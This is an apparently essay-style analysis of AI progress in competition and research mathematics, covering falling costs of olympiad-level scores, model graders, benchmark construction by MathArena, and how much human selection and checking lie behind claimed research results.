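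Cline's cheapest gold is much less convincing. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points for 12 cents, one point above the gold cutoff. The graders saw several attempts at each problem and only the best one counted, so the score is a form of pass@k. The graders were also language models, and they gave nine of the 30 points as partial credit for incomplete solutions. Nvidia's model graders had given its 2026 system two points too many, both on incomplete solutions. An error of that size would put DeepSeek at 28 points, below the cutoff.

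A lower price also doesn't always mean less computation. Among open-weight models, which any company can host, the price on the mock AIME fell by a factor of only 4.7 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to competition, which forced sellers of closed models to accept lower margins. They estimate that better algorithms made a given score about three times cheaper each year. Margins can't shrink forever, so the yearly price drop of 5 to 10 times may not last.

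NPR's illustrative price for Navier–Stokes was $6 million to $10 million. If costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a problem of similar difficulty would cost between $6,000 and $80,000 after three years. The forecast fall in costs is well supported for contest problems but is still a guess for famous open ones. None of the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied requires a mathematical proof, and nobody has repeated a search on the scale of the Navier–Stokes one to see whether it has become cheaper.

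### Computation and expertise

Results that depend on a lot of computation should become easy to repeat, because a developer with enough money can buy more attempts and tokens, and the price of both is falling. Results that depend on a lot of expert time may stay hard to repeat unless models take over the experts' work. Few people can write a good evaluator for a question in geometry, pick open problems worth solving, or tell whether a proof in their field is new, and higher pay doesn't quickly produce more of them.

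| Input | Olympiad problems | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and tokens | Fell from dozens of attempts to one for the best models | Range from one agent to 10,000 |
| Stating the problem | Experts wrote Lean versions in 2024; newer models read the official text | Models draft Lean statements and people check them |
| Choosing the problem | The IMO Jury does it | Mostly mathematicians and the developer |
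| Checking the result | Model juries come close to human grades | Lean checks the logic; people judge meaning, novelty and importance |

Models have taken over some expert work, including grading. MathArena's jury of models gave almost every proof from the 2026 USAMO the same score as the human reviewers. However, the jury needed a marking scheme for each problem, which a model drafted. The MathArena team had to revise most of the schemes heavily, because some gave no credit for small variations on a valid approach. Small wording problems also often misled the jury. Preparing these instructions used up some of the time that experts saved on grading.

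Training data has changed in a similar way. Google DeepMind thanked 50 experts for data and evaluations after its 2025 gold. Moshkov and colleagues at Nvidia fine-tuned one version of their olympiad model on 414,890 examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs. They took human-written problems from a contest mathematics forum and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write the proof attempts, so experts no longer had to write the solutions.

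Choosing test problems is still laborious. MathArena builds a monthly test from the abstracts of new mathematics papers. A model proposes about 200 questions, and around 30 survive automatic filters and human review. For another test, the team collected problems that the best models of August 2025 couldn't solve. Careful checking showed that half of the 24 questions in a late version were flawed. When a model fails a question, someone has to check whether the question itself is flawed. This work grows as models improve, because flawed questions make up a larger share of those the models still fail.

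### Winning a contest

The claim that a model can win an olympiad now needs little discounting. Contests supply suitable problems with known solutions, clear wording and experienced graders, all of which are scarce in research. Developers mainly added computation and software, and these inputs have shrunk the most. Riehl's objection to best-of-n doesn't apply to GPT-5.4's average on the USAMO, or to solutions that Anthropic chose before anyone graded them.

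No official entry has yet submitted one attempt per problem and reported its token count, which would settle the remaining doubt. Official graders marked Nvidia's proofs in 2026, but a very large search produced those proofs. The single-attempt scores rely on MathArena's reviewers and Anthropic's experts.

The new scores don't show that the 2025 systems could have won gold with one attempt, and Riehl was right at the time to question the comparison with students. But the conclusion that the medals were mostly a product of heavy sampling, and would stay that way, proved wrong within a year.

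### Doing research unaided

The claim that a model can do research unaided still needs a large discount, mainly because of the work people do. Early successes on Erdős problems show how much depends on people choosing the problems and checking the solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that people generally regard the problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved around January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. One of them, number 397, had already appeared on China's 2012 selection test for the IMO.

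Models also have trouble judging whether a claim is true. In its BrokenArXiv test, MathArena alters results from recent papers to make them false but plausible, then asks models to prove them. A model loses points if it claims to have a proof. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 37.7%, and most other models in MathArena's main comparison scored below 20%. This matters for research because nobody knows in advance whether an open conjecture is true.

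More computation helped only partly. MathArena gave three models a short version of Huang and Yang's loop, with up to two rounds of criticism and revision. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 13.8% to 34.8%, while GLM 5.1 barely changed. Changing the question helped more. When MathArena asked whether each statement was true or false, Gemini recognised 60.7% of the false ones. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore affect the result a good deal, as mathematicians' advice did with AlphaEvolve. Judging by GPT-5.5's score, this weakness seems to be shrinking too, but the model still missed many false claims that a person would have to catch.

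The sceptics of 2025 underestimated how soon AI would prove important theorems. Davis and Marcus wrote that AI systems had autonomously proved only one theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. They dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI would be a world-class mathematician within a year. Fourteen months later OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof. People at OpenAI had chosen the target and moved agents towards it, so the proof doesn't fully vindicate Schmidt, but it far exceeds what Davis and Marcus expected.

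By October, the proving step seemed to need little human help, if OpenAI's account of its single-prompt results is right. People still selected the results worth publishing.

It therefore helps to distinguish proving a well-stated theorem unaided from doing research unaided. Models may be able to do the first, and the evidence for this is strong and growing. Research also includes deciding which question to ask, recognising an old answer and explaining why a new one matters, and MathArena's team lists conjecturing and conveying ideas among the abilities its tests don't measure. A better test would give a model a field instead of a list of problems, and specialists would read everything it submitted without the developer screening the results first.
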